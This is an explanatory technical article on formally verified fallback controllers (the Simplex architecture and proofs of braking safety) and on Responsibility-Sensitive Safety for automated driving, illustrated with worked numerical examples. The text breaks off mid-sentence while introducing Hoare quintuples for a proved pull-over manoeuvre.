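# Formally verified fallback controllers and the meaning of safety in driving and robotics

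## How a fallback controller is built and what a proof of its safety says

A fallback controller is a simple control program that takes over a machine from a more capable main controller when danger is near. The main controller handles normal operation, such as driving a car, moving a robot arm or keeping a walking robot upright. It is usually too complicated for anyone to check every case in advance, especially when it contains a neural network. Often the fallback only has to bring the machine to a stop, and because this task is so small, engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that the fallback succeeds.

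Proofs of this kind are part of formal verification. They start from a written model of the machine and a written definition of safety, and software carries out or checks the steps. A proof covers every situation the model allows, possibly infinitely many, whereas a road test covers only the situations that came up during the drive. But the proof holds only for the model and definition that people chose. Choosing them is hard for machines that move among people, because even a sudden stop can hurt someone.

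### The Simplex architecture

The standard design, the Simplex architecture, has a main controller, a fallback controller and a switch that selects which of the two is in command. At regular intervals, the switch reads the machine's state and calculates which states the main controller's next command could lead to. If the fallback could still bring the machine to safety from all of those states, the switch lets the command through. Otherwise, the fallback takes over.

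Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute first developed the design to let engineers upgrade running feedback control and radar systems, even if the new software or hardware had faults. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes plants and defence systems that ran on outdated computers because people were afraid to change them. In one anecdote, the technician who wrote the control code for a production line had left the company, and the last attempt to modify the code had stopped the whole process. The line manager rejected an improvement that had already worked in a pilot plant.

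Running the same program on three computers and taking a majority vote does not protect against design errors, because all three copies contain the same ones. If one copy is upgraded, the other two outvote it even when the upgrade is an improvement. Sha and colleagues instead allowed the controllers to differ, provided that each meets the same requirements. They compared this to the oxygen masks in an airliner, which work differently from the pressurised cabin but are enough to keep passengers alive. They demonstrated the design with a computer balancing an upright pendulum. Members of the audience could rewrite the control software while it ran, adding any bugs they liked, without making the balancing worse. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) then applied the design to a vapour deposition process used in semiconductor manufacturing.

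The 1995 design required a safety controller only if the controlled system was not "fail-safe", meaning that a fault could do damage before the system came to rest. A moving car needs one because it keeps rolling even with every computer off.

Such a system can be proved safe even when the main controller is a black box. Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explained why with an analogy from sorting. Suppose a programmer has a slow sorting program that has been proved correct and a fast one that has not. The fast program may rearrange the list but not add or delete anything. If a small checker finds the result out of order, or a timer runs out, the slow program sorts the list instead. The combination always sorts correctly, no matter who wrote the fast program. Control is harder, because often nobody can tell whether a steering command is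 correct. Sha argued that it is enough to know that the machine will still be in a recoverable condition after the command. He gave the example of the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a second one based on control laws from the 747 that had been in use for more than 25 years. The first controller should keep the aircraft within the range of flight that the second can handle.

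*An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) states the safety argument formally. The *recoverable region* is the set of states from which the fallback can keep the machine safe. It must contain no unsafe state, and a machine that starts inside it and runs under the fallback must never leave it. Suppose the machine is inside the region at one check. The switch passes the main controller's command only if it calculates that the machine will still be inside at the next check. Otherwise the fallback takes over and keeps the machine inside. Either way, the machine is inside at the next check, and the same reasoning applies to every check after that. The proof does not depend on how the main controller works, so it gets no harder as that controller grows. The proof would become difficult again if the fallback were itself a neural network.

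The induction also depends on the computer running the software. Sha listed three things to verify: that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part gets computing time when it needs it, and that it works correctly under all the faults the designers considered.

Every proof of this sort uses a few more terms. The *specification* states precisely what the system must never do, or must eventually do. An *assumption* is an unproved condition on the machine, its sensors or other people that the proof relies on. An *invariant set* is a set of states that the system can always be kept inside once it enters. A recoverable region is an invariant set when the fallback is in control. A *safe state* is a condition in which the system may remain without further action, such as standing still on a road shoulder.

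Specifications can require safety, which in the technical sense means that nothing bad ever happens, or liveness, which means that something good eventually does, such as the car arriving. A controller can easily meet a safety requirement without meeting a liveness one. In one experiment, Maderbacher and colleagues began with a fallback that only stopped a racing car, for use when the car was near the centre line and pointing along the track. This trivially met the requirement to stay on the track for ever. Most work on fallbacks concerns safety alone, but the same team also handled liveness with a deadline. Their racing car had to get off the kerb strip within two time units of touching it, and a water tank that had run low had to refill within thirty.

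### A car that must stop before an obstacle

In one example, a car drives along a straight road at speed v toward a stationary obstacle at distance d. The brakes slow it at b = 5 m/s², the engine accelerates it at up to A = 2 m/s², and the switch checks the situation every T = 0.1 s. The specification is that d never falls below zero. The switching rule below comes from *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022), which proves a controller of this form correct with a theorem prover.

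A car at speed v needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. At 10 m/s that is 100/10 = 10 m. The recoverable region therefore consists of all states with

v² ≤ 2·b·d.

*Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012) proves that a braking car stays before a stoplight if and only if this inequality holds at the start. The region therefore contains exactly the states from which full braking stops the car in time.

The switch cannot wait until the gap has shrunk to 10 m, however. It looks only ten times a second, and between two looks the main controller may do the worst thing possible, which is to accelerate fully. In 0.1 s the car would then cover 10 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 1.01 m and reach 10.2 m/s. Braking from 10.2 m/s takes 10.2²/10 = 10.404 m. So the switch must act unless at least 1.01 + 10.404 = 11.414 m remain. In general, the main controller may stay in command only if

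d ≥ v·T + ½·A·T² + (v + A·T)²/(2b).

The additional 1.414 m is needed because the checks happen only every tenth of a second. With a check every half second, the threshold would be 17.35 m.

If the car is 11.414 m from the obstacle and the main controller accelerates, the car is moving at 10.2 m/s with 10.404 m left at the next check. The rule now requires 11.846 m, so the fallback brakes and the car stops just at the obstacle. If the switch had passed the same command at 11.3 m, the car would have hit the obstacle at about 1.1 m/s.

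A car that starts anywhere in the recoverable region, where v² − 2·b·d is zero or negative, stays in it. While the fallback brakes, v² and 2·b·d both fall by 2b for every metre travelled, so their difference does not change. While the main controller is in command, the rule ensures there is enough room for the worst acceleration plus a full stop, so the difference is still at most zero at the next check. These are the only two cases, so the condition v² ≤ 2·b·d is an invariant. Since v² is never negative, the condition implies that d is never negative either, which is the specification. Once the car has stopped, the fallback keeps it stopped, which is a safe state.

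Suppose the road ices over, so the brakes deliver only 2 m/s², and the fallback takes over at 10.2 m/s with 10.404 m left. The car needs about 26 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at 7.9 m/s. Each metre of braking now reduces v² by only 4, instead of the 10 assumed in the proof, so v² − 2·b·d rises above zero as soon as braking begins. The proof is still valid, but only for a car that brakes at 5 m/s². The car would also hit the obstacle if its sensors overstated the gap, because the proof assumes that d is correct.

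An engineer can respond in two ways. The first is to use a smaller b in the rule. With 2 m/s², the switch would act at about 27 m, and the car would brake far too early on dry roads. Selvaraj and colleagues include a modest margin of this sort by having their rule assume gentler braking than the fallback applies. The second is to exclude ice from the *operational design domain*, the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which an automated system is designed to work. This resolves the problem formally, but the car still has to detect that it has left the domain.

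A proof's assumptions can also allow an unsafe controller to be proved safe. Some assumptions are unavoidable. If an obstacle may appear directly in front of a moving car, no controller can guarantee safety, so Selvaraj and colleagues assumed that the obstacle is never closer than the braking distance. They then gave an example of a faulty switch that checked only that the car would not reach the obstacle before the next check. In the example above, this switch would let the main controller continue until 1.01 m remained. The theorem prover accepted it because the model applied the assumption about the obstacle again at every check. Whenever the car had come too close, the model therefore allowed only continuations in which the obstacle had moved away.

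In their second faulty model, an assumption about the main controller was so strong that the car could never hit anything, whatever the fallback did. The proof also succeeded there, but it didn't test the fallback. They fix the first error with a stronger invariant that already implies the assumption about the obstacle. To detect the second, they delete the fallback from the model and see whether the theorem still holds. If it does, the proof didn't depend on the fallback. These checks are useful, but they catch only two of the many errors a modeller can make.

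### Four ways to obtain a proof

The safety proof for the braking car can be done by hand. Real machines have more variables and more complicated physics, and engineers use four main methods to produce safety proofs for them.

In **theorem proving**, the user writes the whole system as a *hybrid program*, which mixes ordinary program steps with differential equations. For the car it is a loop: the main controller picks any acceleration within its limits, the switch tests it and may replace it with braking, and then position and speed evolve for at most T seconds. The safety claim is that every possible run of this loop keeps d at or above zero. A liveness claim would use the weaker form, that some run reaches the goal. *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera* (Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues, 2015), a tutorial for one theorem prover, gives three conditions to prove for an invariant: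 it holds at the start, each pass through the loop preserves it, and it implies the specification. For the car, v² ≤ 2·b·d meets all three. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) contains a proof with the same structure for the decision module of an automated car. The module tests for the minimal safe distance over one control cycle, and the invariant uses that distance for a cycle of length zero. The two distances are similar to the 11.414 m and the 10 m above.

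NASA researchers Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, expressed the whole Simplex architecture as a hybrid program in the theorem prover PVS. They proved a general rule that breaks the safety of any such system into three smaller claims, involving the safety property, the condition that the switch monitors, and a handover condition from which the fallback can keep the system safe.

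1. At the start the system is safe, and either the monitored condition or the handover condition holds.
2. Whenever the main controller runs under monitoring, the system stays safe, and if the monitored condition fails, the handover condition holds.
3. From the handover condition, the fallback keeps the system safe however long it runs.

In the braking example, the monitored condition is the 11.414 m rule and the handover condition is v² ≤ 2·b·d. If an engineer fills in these pieces for a new machine and proves the three claims, it follows that the whole system is safe. Slagel and colleagues tried the framework on a vehicle that must keep a set distance from a wall, and assumed nothing about its main controller except a limit on its acceleration. They report that attempting the proof led them to the limit on the time between checks. They left open when control should return to the main controller,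 and they did not address the difficulties of putting such a system into an industrial product.

Theorem proving works with letters in place of numbers, so one proof covers every speed, braking strength and checking interval. Its main limits are human effort and the time needed for arithmetic. In hard cases, a person who understands the system has to supply the invariant, and as Quesel and colleagues explain, no tool can verify all hybrid systems fully automatically. The proofs also end in purely arithmetic questions, and the worst-case time to settle these grows doubly exponentially.

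In **reachability analysis**, a program computes the *reachable set*, all states the system could be in at a given time, and checks that it contains nothing unsafe. For the braking car, the program might start with all speeds from 9.9 to 10 m/s and all gaps from 12 to 12.5 m. It computes a set guaranteed to include every state the car could be in 0.1 s later, then repeats the step from that set. Eventually the car is standing still with 2 to 2.7 m to spare, and each new set lies inside the earlier ones, so the program can stop. All the states in the computed sets are then part of a recoverable region.

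Reachability analysis requires concrete numbers and a fairly simple model, but no clever guess at an invariant. Exact reachable sets are generally impossible to compute, so the tools compute larger sets that contain them, and the errors accumulate with every step. If the enlarged set includes an unsafe state, the result is inconclusive. If the set never stabilizes, the analysis cannot prove safety for unlimited time. Even a successful analysis tends to prove safety for too small a region, so the fallback takes over needlessly.

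Maderbacher and colleagues modelled their racing car as a point that can change speed instantly, with its heading rounded to one of 36 directions. On a desktop computer, computing the first recoverable region took about 20 minutes. After that, the routine check of whether to switch took about 10 milliseconds, and a proof that enlarged the region when the main controller would have left it took under a second. An earlier system, described in *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016), ran such computations in real time on small embedded processors and more than doubled the size of the verified region for a pendulum.

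A **barrier function** assigns each state a number that is higher for every unsafe state than for any starting state and never rises as the system moves. If such a function exists, the system can never get from a starting state to an unsafe one. For the braking car, one barrier function is v² − 2·b·d. It is at most zero wherever braking may safely begin, positive wherever the car has passed the obstacle, and constant under full braking. Checking these three facts takes a few lines of algebra and no simulation.

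Designers can also use the function to choose commands, in which case it is called a control barrier function. A single filter then replaces the separate fallback controller and switch. It allows any acceleration that does not make the function's value fall towards zero too fast. Far from the obstacle, the filter passes the main controller's command unchanged. Closer in, it reduces the acceleration requested, and at the boundary, where the value is zero, it allows only full braking.

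The method does not divide the space of states into small pieces, so it can reach larger systems than methods that do. However, the function is hard to find. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) points out that for nonlinear systems a failed search is inconclusive, because the system may still be safe. Requiring that the value never rise also rules out functions that would otherwise work, and some newer variants allow a few small increases. Ordinary barrier functions suit safety better than liveness because they compare each state only with the next one.

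**Automatic synthesis.** In synthesis, the computer constructs the controller from the specification, whereas the other three methods can start with a fallback that somebody has designed. A common approach replaces the continuous system with a finite table. For the car, the table divides gaps and speeds into cells. The computer marks every cell that contains a collision, then marks each cell from which every available command might lead to a marked cell, and repeats this second step until no more cells are marked. The unmarked cells form an invariant set whose stepped boundary lies just inside the curve v² = 2·b·d. The fallback consists of the commands that keep the car in this set.

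The table grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 steps each for gap and speed, it has 10,000 cells, but a car model with six variables would need 100⁶, or a trillion. Samari and colleagues call this growth the well-known obstacle of the approach, and add that with many such tables, failing to find a controller does not mean that none exists. Searching for partial repairs is also slow. When Maderbacher and colleagues had a program extend the stop-only fallback by trying short sequences of turns, ten simulated laps took 4 hours on one track and 18 on another. They advise doing this search in a simulator before the real car drives.

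In their classical form, all four methods need an accurate model of the machine. Samari and colleagues note that in practice such models are often missing, too simplified or too complex to use. Many researchers now try to work from recorded data instead, and some of the resulting guarantees are statistical.

### The definition of safety comes from outside

Each method starts from a requirement that a person wrote, here "d never falls below zero", and none of them can show whether it was the right requirement. Small differences in wording matter. In their tutorial, Quesel and colleagues express "a car never travels backwards" in two ways, either that its speed is never negative or that it is never behind its starting point. A car that drives forward ten metres and then reverses five satisfies the second but violates the first.

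The braking car's specification counts only contact with the obstacle as harm, yet a car that stops with its bumper touching the obstacle still passes. That car would fail NASA's version, which requires a distance from the wall. Neither specification covers passengers thrown forward, or the driver behind, who may run into a car that brakes at full strength for a plastic bag. Quesel and colleagues observe that once other vehicles are involved, safety becomes a question of who is to blame for an accident. The proof's assumptions are also a choice. Here, obstacles are assumed never to appear within the braking distance, so the theorem does not cover a child who steps out between parked cars.

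The industry calls an acceptable final state for the car a *minimal risk condition*. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, defines it as a "stable, stopped condition" to which a driver or automated system brings the vehicle when it cannot continue its trip, to reduce the risk of "a collision or other loss". In January 2020 the definition was a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised". By June of that year, the definition required the vehicle to be stopped but the risk only to be reduced. In 2022 the risk of a "crash" became the risk of a collision or other loss, which covers harms that the first version left out.

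BSI adds that the condition depends heavily on the operational design domain and on what went wrong. A car on a motorway with a minor sensor fault might pull onto the hard shoulder and switch on its hazard lights, while a slow city shuttle with a broken forward laser sensor might stop where it is. The proof about the braking car does not distinguish either of these from a stop in the middle lane of the motorway, because all three satisfy v = 0 with d ≥ 0.

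## Following another car: safety defined as not causing the crash

The obstacle in the braking example stood still, but most obstacles on a road are moving vehicles driven by other people. A car waiting at a red light is already in the safe state its fallback aims for, yet the driver behind can still run into it. No fallback can meet a specification that forbids every collision if other cars may do anything physically possible.

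*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a specification that a car can meet, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The three researchers worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. Under RSS, a car must never cause a collision and must be careful enough to make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes, but it may still be in a collision that someone else causes.

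Their example is a car in the middle lane of a highway with other cars ahead, behind and on both sides. If those cars close in, nothing the middle car does will help. They wrote that a rule against getting into that position would amount to "staying in the parking lot". *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018), from a different group, also states that no single car can ensure absolute safety by its own behaviour.

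The Mobileye team wanted a formal definition because they thought test driving could never establish that a self-driving car was safe. Human driving causes roughly one death per million hours. Showing statistically that a machine is a thousand times safer would take about a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles an hour, and those miles would have to be driven again after any change to the planning software.

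RSS bases its definition of safety on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to use reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Drivers could not drive at all if they allowed for the worst from everybody, so they make assumptions about how badly others will behave. RSS expresses these assumptions mathematically, under five rules: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, treat right of way as something others give you, be careful where you can't see far, and avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another. Most of the formal work and debate concerns the first rule.

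### The safe following distance

Two cars drive in the same lane, the rear one at speed v_r and the front one at v_f. In the worst case RSS considers, the front car suddenly brakes at b_front, the hardest braking anyone expects of it. The rear car needs a response time ρ before it reacts, and during that time it may even be accelerating at A. It then brakes at b_rear or harder until it stops. The gap is safe if the rear car still stops behind the front one:

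d = v_r·ρ + ½·A·ρ² + (v_r + A·ρ)²/(2·b_rear) − v_f²/(2·b_front),

or zero if this comes out negative.

The first three terms are the same as for the stationary obstacle, except that the response time replaces the time between checks. The last term accounts for the front car's stopping distance, which the rear car can also use.

The table below gives the terms when both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a response time of 1 s and an acceleration of 2 m/s². The front car brakes at 8 m/s² in both columns.

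| Term | Rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | Rear car brakes at 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered at 30 m/s before reacting | 30 m | 30 m |
| Extra distance from accelerating meanwhile | 1 m | 1 m |
| Rear car's braking distance from 32 m/s | 128 m | 64 m |
| Front car's braking distance from 30 m/s | −56.25 m | −56.25 m |
| Safe distance | 102.75 m | 38.75 m |

The road, the speeds and the formula are the same in both columns, and the proof is equally valid for both. But a car following at 60 m is dangerous under the first column's parameters and safe under the second's. The parameters are therefore part of the definition of safety, and agreeing to the formula without seeing them settles very little about which distances count as safe.

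As with the braking car on ice, a wrong value for the car's braking can lead to a crash. A car that keeps the 38.75 m gap but can brake at only 4 m/s² hits the braking front car at a relative speed of about 19 m/s.

Setting b_front to its largest possible value would cover every case. If the front car could stop on the spot, the last term would be zero and the first column would give 159 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rejected this because every car would then have to treat the one ahead as stationary, and traffic could not flow normally.

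### The rule as a switch and a fallback

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes each RSS rule as a safety condition paired with a *proper response*. A car can check the condition from present positions and speeds, and the proper response is the manoeuvre it must perform when the condition is about to fail. In a Simplex architecture, the condition would be the switch and the proper response would be the fallback controller.

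While the gap is safe, the main controller may take any action within the car's limits. Once the gap becomes unsafe, the car may do anything for ρ seconds except accelerate harder than A. After that, it must brake at b_rear or more for as long as the gap stays unsafe. If it stops and the gap is still unsafe, it must not set off again. The restrictions on the main controller end as soon as the gap is safe, whereas NASA's general framework left open when they should end.

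Hasuo reads b_rear as the hardest *comfortable* braking. On this reading, the fallback brakes gently rather than making an emergency stop, which is why the distance in the first column is long.

The proof starts at the moment when the gap is only just safe. The front car then brakes at b_front and the rear car accelerates for the whole response time, which is the worst the assumptions allow. If the front car starts out faster, the gap grows at first. Once the rear car is faster, it stays faster until it stops, because the front car brakes harder. So once the gap starts to shrink, it keeps shrinking until the rear car stops. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when the rear car has stopped. The cars aren't touching at the start, and the formula guarantees that they aren't touching at the end, so they don't touch in between.

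This covers one braking episode. Each episode ends when the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped, and a stopped car waits until the gap is safe. The next episode starts from the same conditions, so induction extends the result to the whole drive.

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked the argument in the theorem prover KeYmaera X. Their invariant requires that the rear car, braking at b_rear, would never stop beyond the point where the front car would stop if it braked at b_front. They proved a similar result for two cars driving towards each other, where both must brake. They also simulated a faulty controller that kept accelerating for one time step too long and caused a crash. A monitor derived from the formal model raised an alarm at that step, when the proper response would still have prevented the collision.

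Strauss and Mitsch did not address sideways movement, which most real manoeuvres include. RSS defines a sideways safe distance too, and a situation is dangerous only when both distances are too small. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and Fainekos (2020) describe the required responses in *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules*. If the lengthwise gap was the last to become unsafe, the car must brake. If the sideways gap was the last, because a car in the next lane drifted too close, the car must stop moving sideways. Neither response guides the car towards a destination, which a later extension called goal-aware RSS tries to do.

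A car usually has many neighbours. It can calculate an acceleration limit for each one separately and obey the strictest, because RSS never requires a car to speed up in following traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this method could fail if a front car also had to accelerate whenever another car approached fast from behind, because it might then have to brake and accelerate at the same time.

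### An earlier proof for cruise control

Six years earlier, Loos, Platzer and Nistor (2011) at Carnegie Mellon University had described the same conflict in *Adaptive Cruise Control*. Two cars change lanes at the same moment, one moving in front of a third car and the other behind it. The third car would need to slow down for the car ahead and speed up for the car behind, and it cannot do both.

In their design, each car monitors only the car directly ahead. The following car may always brake, but it may accelerate only if it passes a distance test. Multiplying out that test gives the RSS formula, term for term.

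They first proved the two-car case in KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X. They then extended the proof to any number of cars in one lane, to cars that enter and leave the lane, and finally to any number of lanes. The extension to a whole lane matters because reaction delays might add up along a queue until a car far back crashes. This cannot happen in their model, because a car that is safely behind its leader is also safely behind every car further ahead.

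Their theorem rules out all collisions, which sounds stronger than RSS, but it needs stronger assumptions. Every car on the road must run the controller, react within a known time and brake within known limits, which excludes the inattentive driver at the red light. Sensors and radio messages must be accurate, the road must be straight, and a car may enter a lane only where it leaves a safe gap in front and behind.

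RSS gives much the same result under the same kind of assumption. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call it "utopia", meaning that there are no accidents if all road users follow the rules and the assumptions hold. If somebody breaks the rules, the 2011 theorem no longer applies, but RSS is still useful for identifying who broke them.

### Ice, worn brakes and better brakes

The most detailed technical criticism comes from a project that Intel, then Mobileye's parent company, paid for. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) list factors that affect b_rear and b_front, including tyres, brake temperature, puddles, slopes and bends. Bends matter because a tyre that is helping to turn the car has less grip left for braking. The two cars may also be on different surfaces, as when the front car brakes on a cleared track through the snow while the rear car,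 slightly to one side, is on ice.

They then calculated safe distances for two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h) with a response time of half a second. If the rear car brakes at 0.6 to 1 g and the front car at 0.7 to 1 g, the safe distance is 40.5 m. If the rear car is on ice and the front car is on a good surface, it is 727 m, so no single setting suits both cases.

Koopman and colleagues also found crashes that the original formula misses. The formula compares only the final stopping points, which is enough if the front car brakes harder, as the original proof assumes. If the numbers in the first column above are swapped, so that the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4, the formula gives a safe distance of zero, because the rear car would stop well short of the front car's stopping point. But it would hit the front car while both were still moving. The corrected formula gives 7.5 m.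 The error is easy to repair, and the original theorem is true, but it does not cover a rear car with better brakes, which a new automated car may well have.

For the wider problem, they propose dividing the operational design domain into many small "micro-ODDs". One might be a flat, dry, divided highway at 54 to 56 miles an hour, and another an icy hill. Each covers a narrow range of parameters, so a proof can hold within it without forcing the car to drive very slowly everywhere else. The uncertainty is then whether the car has picked the right micro-ODD.

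This is an improvement because it separates what is proved from what is only assigned a probability. But the car still has to notice the ice, just as it would if the whole domain excluded ice. Koopman and colleagues suggest two precautions that are sensible but carry no formal guarantee: cars should test their brakes now and then, and they should treat a bridge as icy in near-freezing weather even if no sensor has detected ice.

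### Is blame the right measure?

If the car in front hits an overturned lorry and stops almost on the spot, a car behind that has kept the full 102.75 m and brakes at the required 4 m/s² will hit it at about 21 m/s, or 76 km/h. The car behind will have obeyed the car-following rule throughout. Hasuo gives the example of a front car struck by a comet and says that the car behind would not be responsible, but that would not make the injuries in either car less severe.

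RSS addresses this with its fifth rule, which requires a car to avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. If the rear car can brake at 8 m/s², it can stop within 95 m, and the rule requires it to. The rule would not help the car following at 38.75 m, because that safe distance was already calculated using the car's maximum braking.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, rewrote part of RSS in a logic that distinguishes what a car will do, can do, ensures and ought to do. By deriving consequences from the rules, they found that RSS allows a car to facilitate an accident between others. They concluded that the proposal needs refining, which leaves open whether better rules could fix this without giving up the idea of responsibility.

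A second weakness, which is harder to repair, is that the theorem is about positions and speeds and contains no concept of fault. Hasuo proves that the proper response avoids a collision, but he argues only informally that it is also *responsible*, because nobody has defined the five principles formally. The claim that a car did not cause a crash therefore depends on people agreeing that the formula captures fault, and a court might not agree.

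Manufacturers would benefit if RSS settled who is liable for a crash. Hasuo argues that unclear liability is holding back automated driving, and that RSS would make it clear that a vehicle that respects its principles is not responsible. Clear liability is useful to everyone, but Mobileye proposed the standard by which others would judge its own crashes. Its paper *Implementing the RSS Model* presents the definitions of blame and danger as a starting point for discussion with regulators and the public.

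Defining safety by blame does have a practical advantage for engineers. Hekmatnejad and colleagues tested a simulated car on a highway where two other cars manoeuvred at random. A specification that only forbids contact also fails when another car swerves into the tested one, and engineers learn little about the tested car's software from such a failure. With RSS as the specification, the search for failures keeps the tests in which the tested car responded wrongly.

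Some exclusion of this kind seems unavoidable, and researchers who use traffic law as the specification make a similar one. But a developer who counts only crashes that are the car's fault will miss harm that the car could have reduced, so RSS is more convincing as a minimum standard of conduct than as a full definition of safety.

### What caution costs

Longer following distances reduce the number of cars a road can carry. If every car were 5 m long and travelled at 30 m/s, a lane would carry about 1,000 cars an hour with gaps of 102.75 m, and almost 2,500 with gaps of 38.75 m. Koopman and colleagues warn that a car with overly conservative settings may be safe but annoying to everyone around it.

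Mobileye's team required from the start that RSS permit agile driving. *On a Formal Model* rejects, for example, a rule that a car may change lanes only if nobody else has to adjust. *Vision Zero* (2019), a follow-up on RSS, repeats the requirement and extends the method to braking assistance for human drivers. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) defends the limit on b_front by arguing that drivers do not expect the car ahead to brake like a race car, and that automated cars would keep extremely long distances all the time if they had to expect this. It argues that the parameters set a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness".

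Automation can ease the conflict a little, because a computer can respond faster than a person. With the 0.3 s response time that Hasuo gives as an example, the 102.75 m shrinks to about 70 m. *Efficiency Analysis of Formally Verified Adaptive Cruise Controllers* (Loos, Witmer and colleagues, 2013) examines how long a car that depends on radio messages should wait for an update from other cars. A longer wait makes the message more likely to arrive, but it lowers the acceleration that is safe in the meantime.

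The rest of the reduction in following distance has to come from assuming that the rear car brakes harder or the front car brakes less hard. Either assumption keeps traffic moving, but the theorem then rules out fewer crashes. Defenders of RSS acknowledge this and argue that human drivers implicitly make the same tradeoff.

### Who sets the numbers

At present, the developer mostly sets the values in RSS. Intel published an open software library for RSS, and Intel's *Parameter Discussion* describes the values in it as "only suggestions and open for discussion". Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the values, since they determine what every driver, human or robotic, may assume about the others.

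Some researchers take the parameter values from traffic. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) applies RSS to drone recordings of German highways, with a response time of 0.6 s, acceleration of 5 m/s², and braking of 6 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car. The rear car's braking value comes from a rule of thumb that German drivers learn, which sets the following distance in metres at half the speed in km/h. At 100 km/h, the rule gives 50 m and the RSS formula gives 48 m. The values reproduce a social norm, and their match with the rule is not evidence that cars on those roads can brake at 6 m/s².

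*SafeCast* (2025), which predicts the movements of surrounding traffic, uses a fixed response time of 0.8 s on highways but estimates acceleration and braking limits from road users' recorded paths, partly to avoid excessive caution. *Naturalistic Driving Behavior*, from Arizona's Institute of Automated Mobility, whose members include Mobileye, describes the institute's similar plan to find representative values in American driving data.

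Measured values are better than guesses, but recordings of ordinary traffic contain few emergency stops. A limit estimated from them may describe how hard people usually brake, while the proof requires a limit on how hard they might brake. And if the values are calibrated to match the gaps people actually keep, the "safe" distance will be shorter in regions where tailgating is common.

The industry's main attempt at a common answer is IEEE 2846, a standard published in April 2022 by the engineering association IEEE. For each driving scenario, it lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that a developer must consider. These assumptions cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". A car that stops dead because it has hit a lorry arguably meets this definition,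 so the definition does not settle the hardest cases. *Overview of P2846* also cites German rules for automated vehicles, which fix what a car may assume about the vehicle ahead, and says that regulation then contained no other assumptions of this kind.

IEEE's working group states that the standard does not cover perception errors or guarantee the safety of the overall system. A companion guide, IEEE 3321, explains how developers can arrive at values and ranges for the standard's assumptions, which leaves much of the choice to them.

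Both RSS and the standard are still in use. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapts RSS to driving software that runs on computers outside the car. According to IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026), the guide came out in April 2025, and an amendment adding more scenarios and kinds of road user to IEEE 2846 followed in May 2026. The group planned a workshop for July 2026 to collect proposals for further work. Its eight voting members include Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nvidia, but not Mobileye or Intel.

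## A proved pull-over manoeuvre with a second fallback behind it

A car can follow every RSS rule in the previous section and still stop in the wrong place. This matters most when the automated system has to give up driving, for instance when the car is leaving its operational design domain. Stopping in a traffic lane would satisfy the car-following rule, but the car should stop on the shoulder. *Goal-Aware RSS for Complex Scenarios via Program Logic* (Hasuo, Eberhart and colleagues, 2022) extends RSS so that one proof covers both avoiding collisions and reaching a chosen stopping point. Japan's National Institute of Informatics, where Hasuo's group works, gives "an emergency stop at a safe point" as an example of such a goal.

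The main example is a road with two traffic lanes and a shoulder. The automated car is in lane 1 and has to cross lane 2 to reach the shoulder. One car in lane 2, the rear neighbour, is roughly level with the automated car, and another, the front neighbour, is further ahead. A third car is ahead in lane 1. The automated car can speed up and merge between the two neighbours, or slow down and merge behind both. If it speeds up, it may overshoot the stopping point.

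The original RSS rules don't help with this choice, because they only cover what to do when another car gets too close. In one simulation in Hasuo (2023), *Proving Safety of Automated Driving Vehicles*, a planner with no safeguard cut in dangerously. With the original RSS rule as its fallback, the same planner avoided the dangerous cut-in but never reached the shoulder. With the goal-aware rule, the car braked, merged behind the other vehicle and stopped where it should. In another simulation, all three versions reached the shoulder safely, but the goal-aware one was faster because it accelerated and merged in front.

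The specification therefore has to include the goal of reaching the shoulder. If it only forbids collisions, a car that misses the shoulder can still satisfy it, and no proof will reveal the problem. In the terms of the first section, the pull-over needs a liveness requirement as well as a safety requirement.

### A statement with five parts

The group writes its proofs in a program logic, a set of rules for deriving true statements about programs. In the classic version, which Tony Hoare published in 1969, a statement consists of a precondition, a program and a postcondition. It means that if the precondition is true when the program starts, the postcondition is true when it ends.

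This is too little for a car, because a postcondition only describes the end of the drive and the car could hit something on the way. The 2022 logic added a condition that must hold throughout. Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, then divided that condition into an assumption about the surroundings and a guarantee about the car. They call the result a Hoare quintuple and write it as

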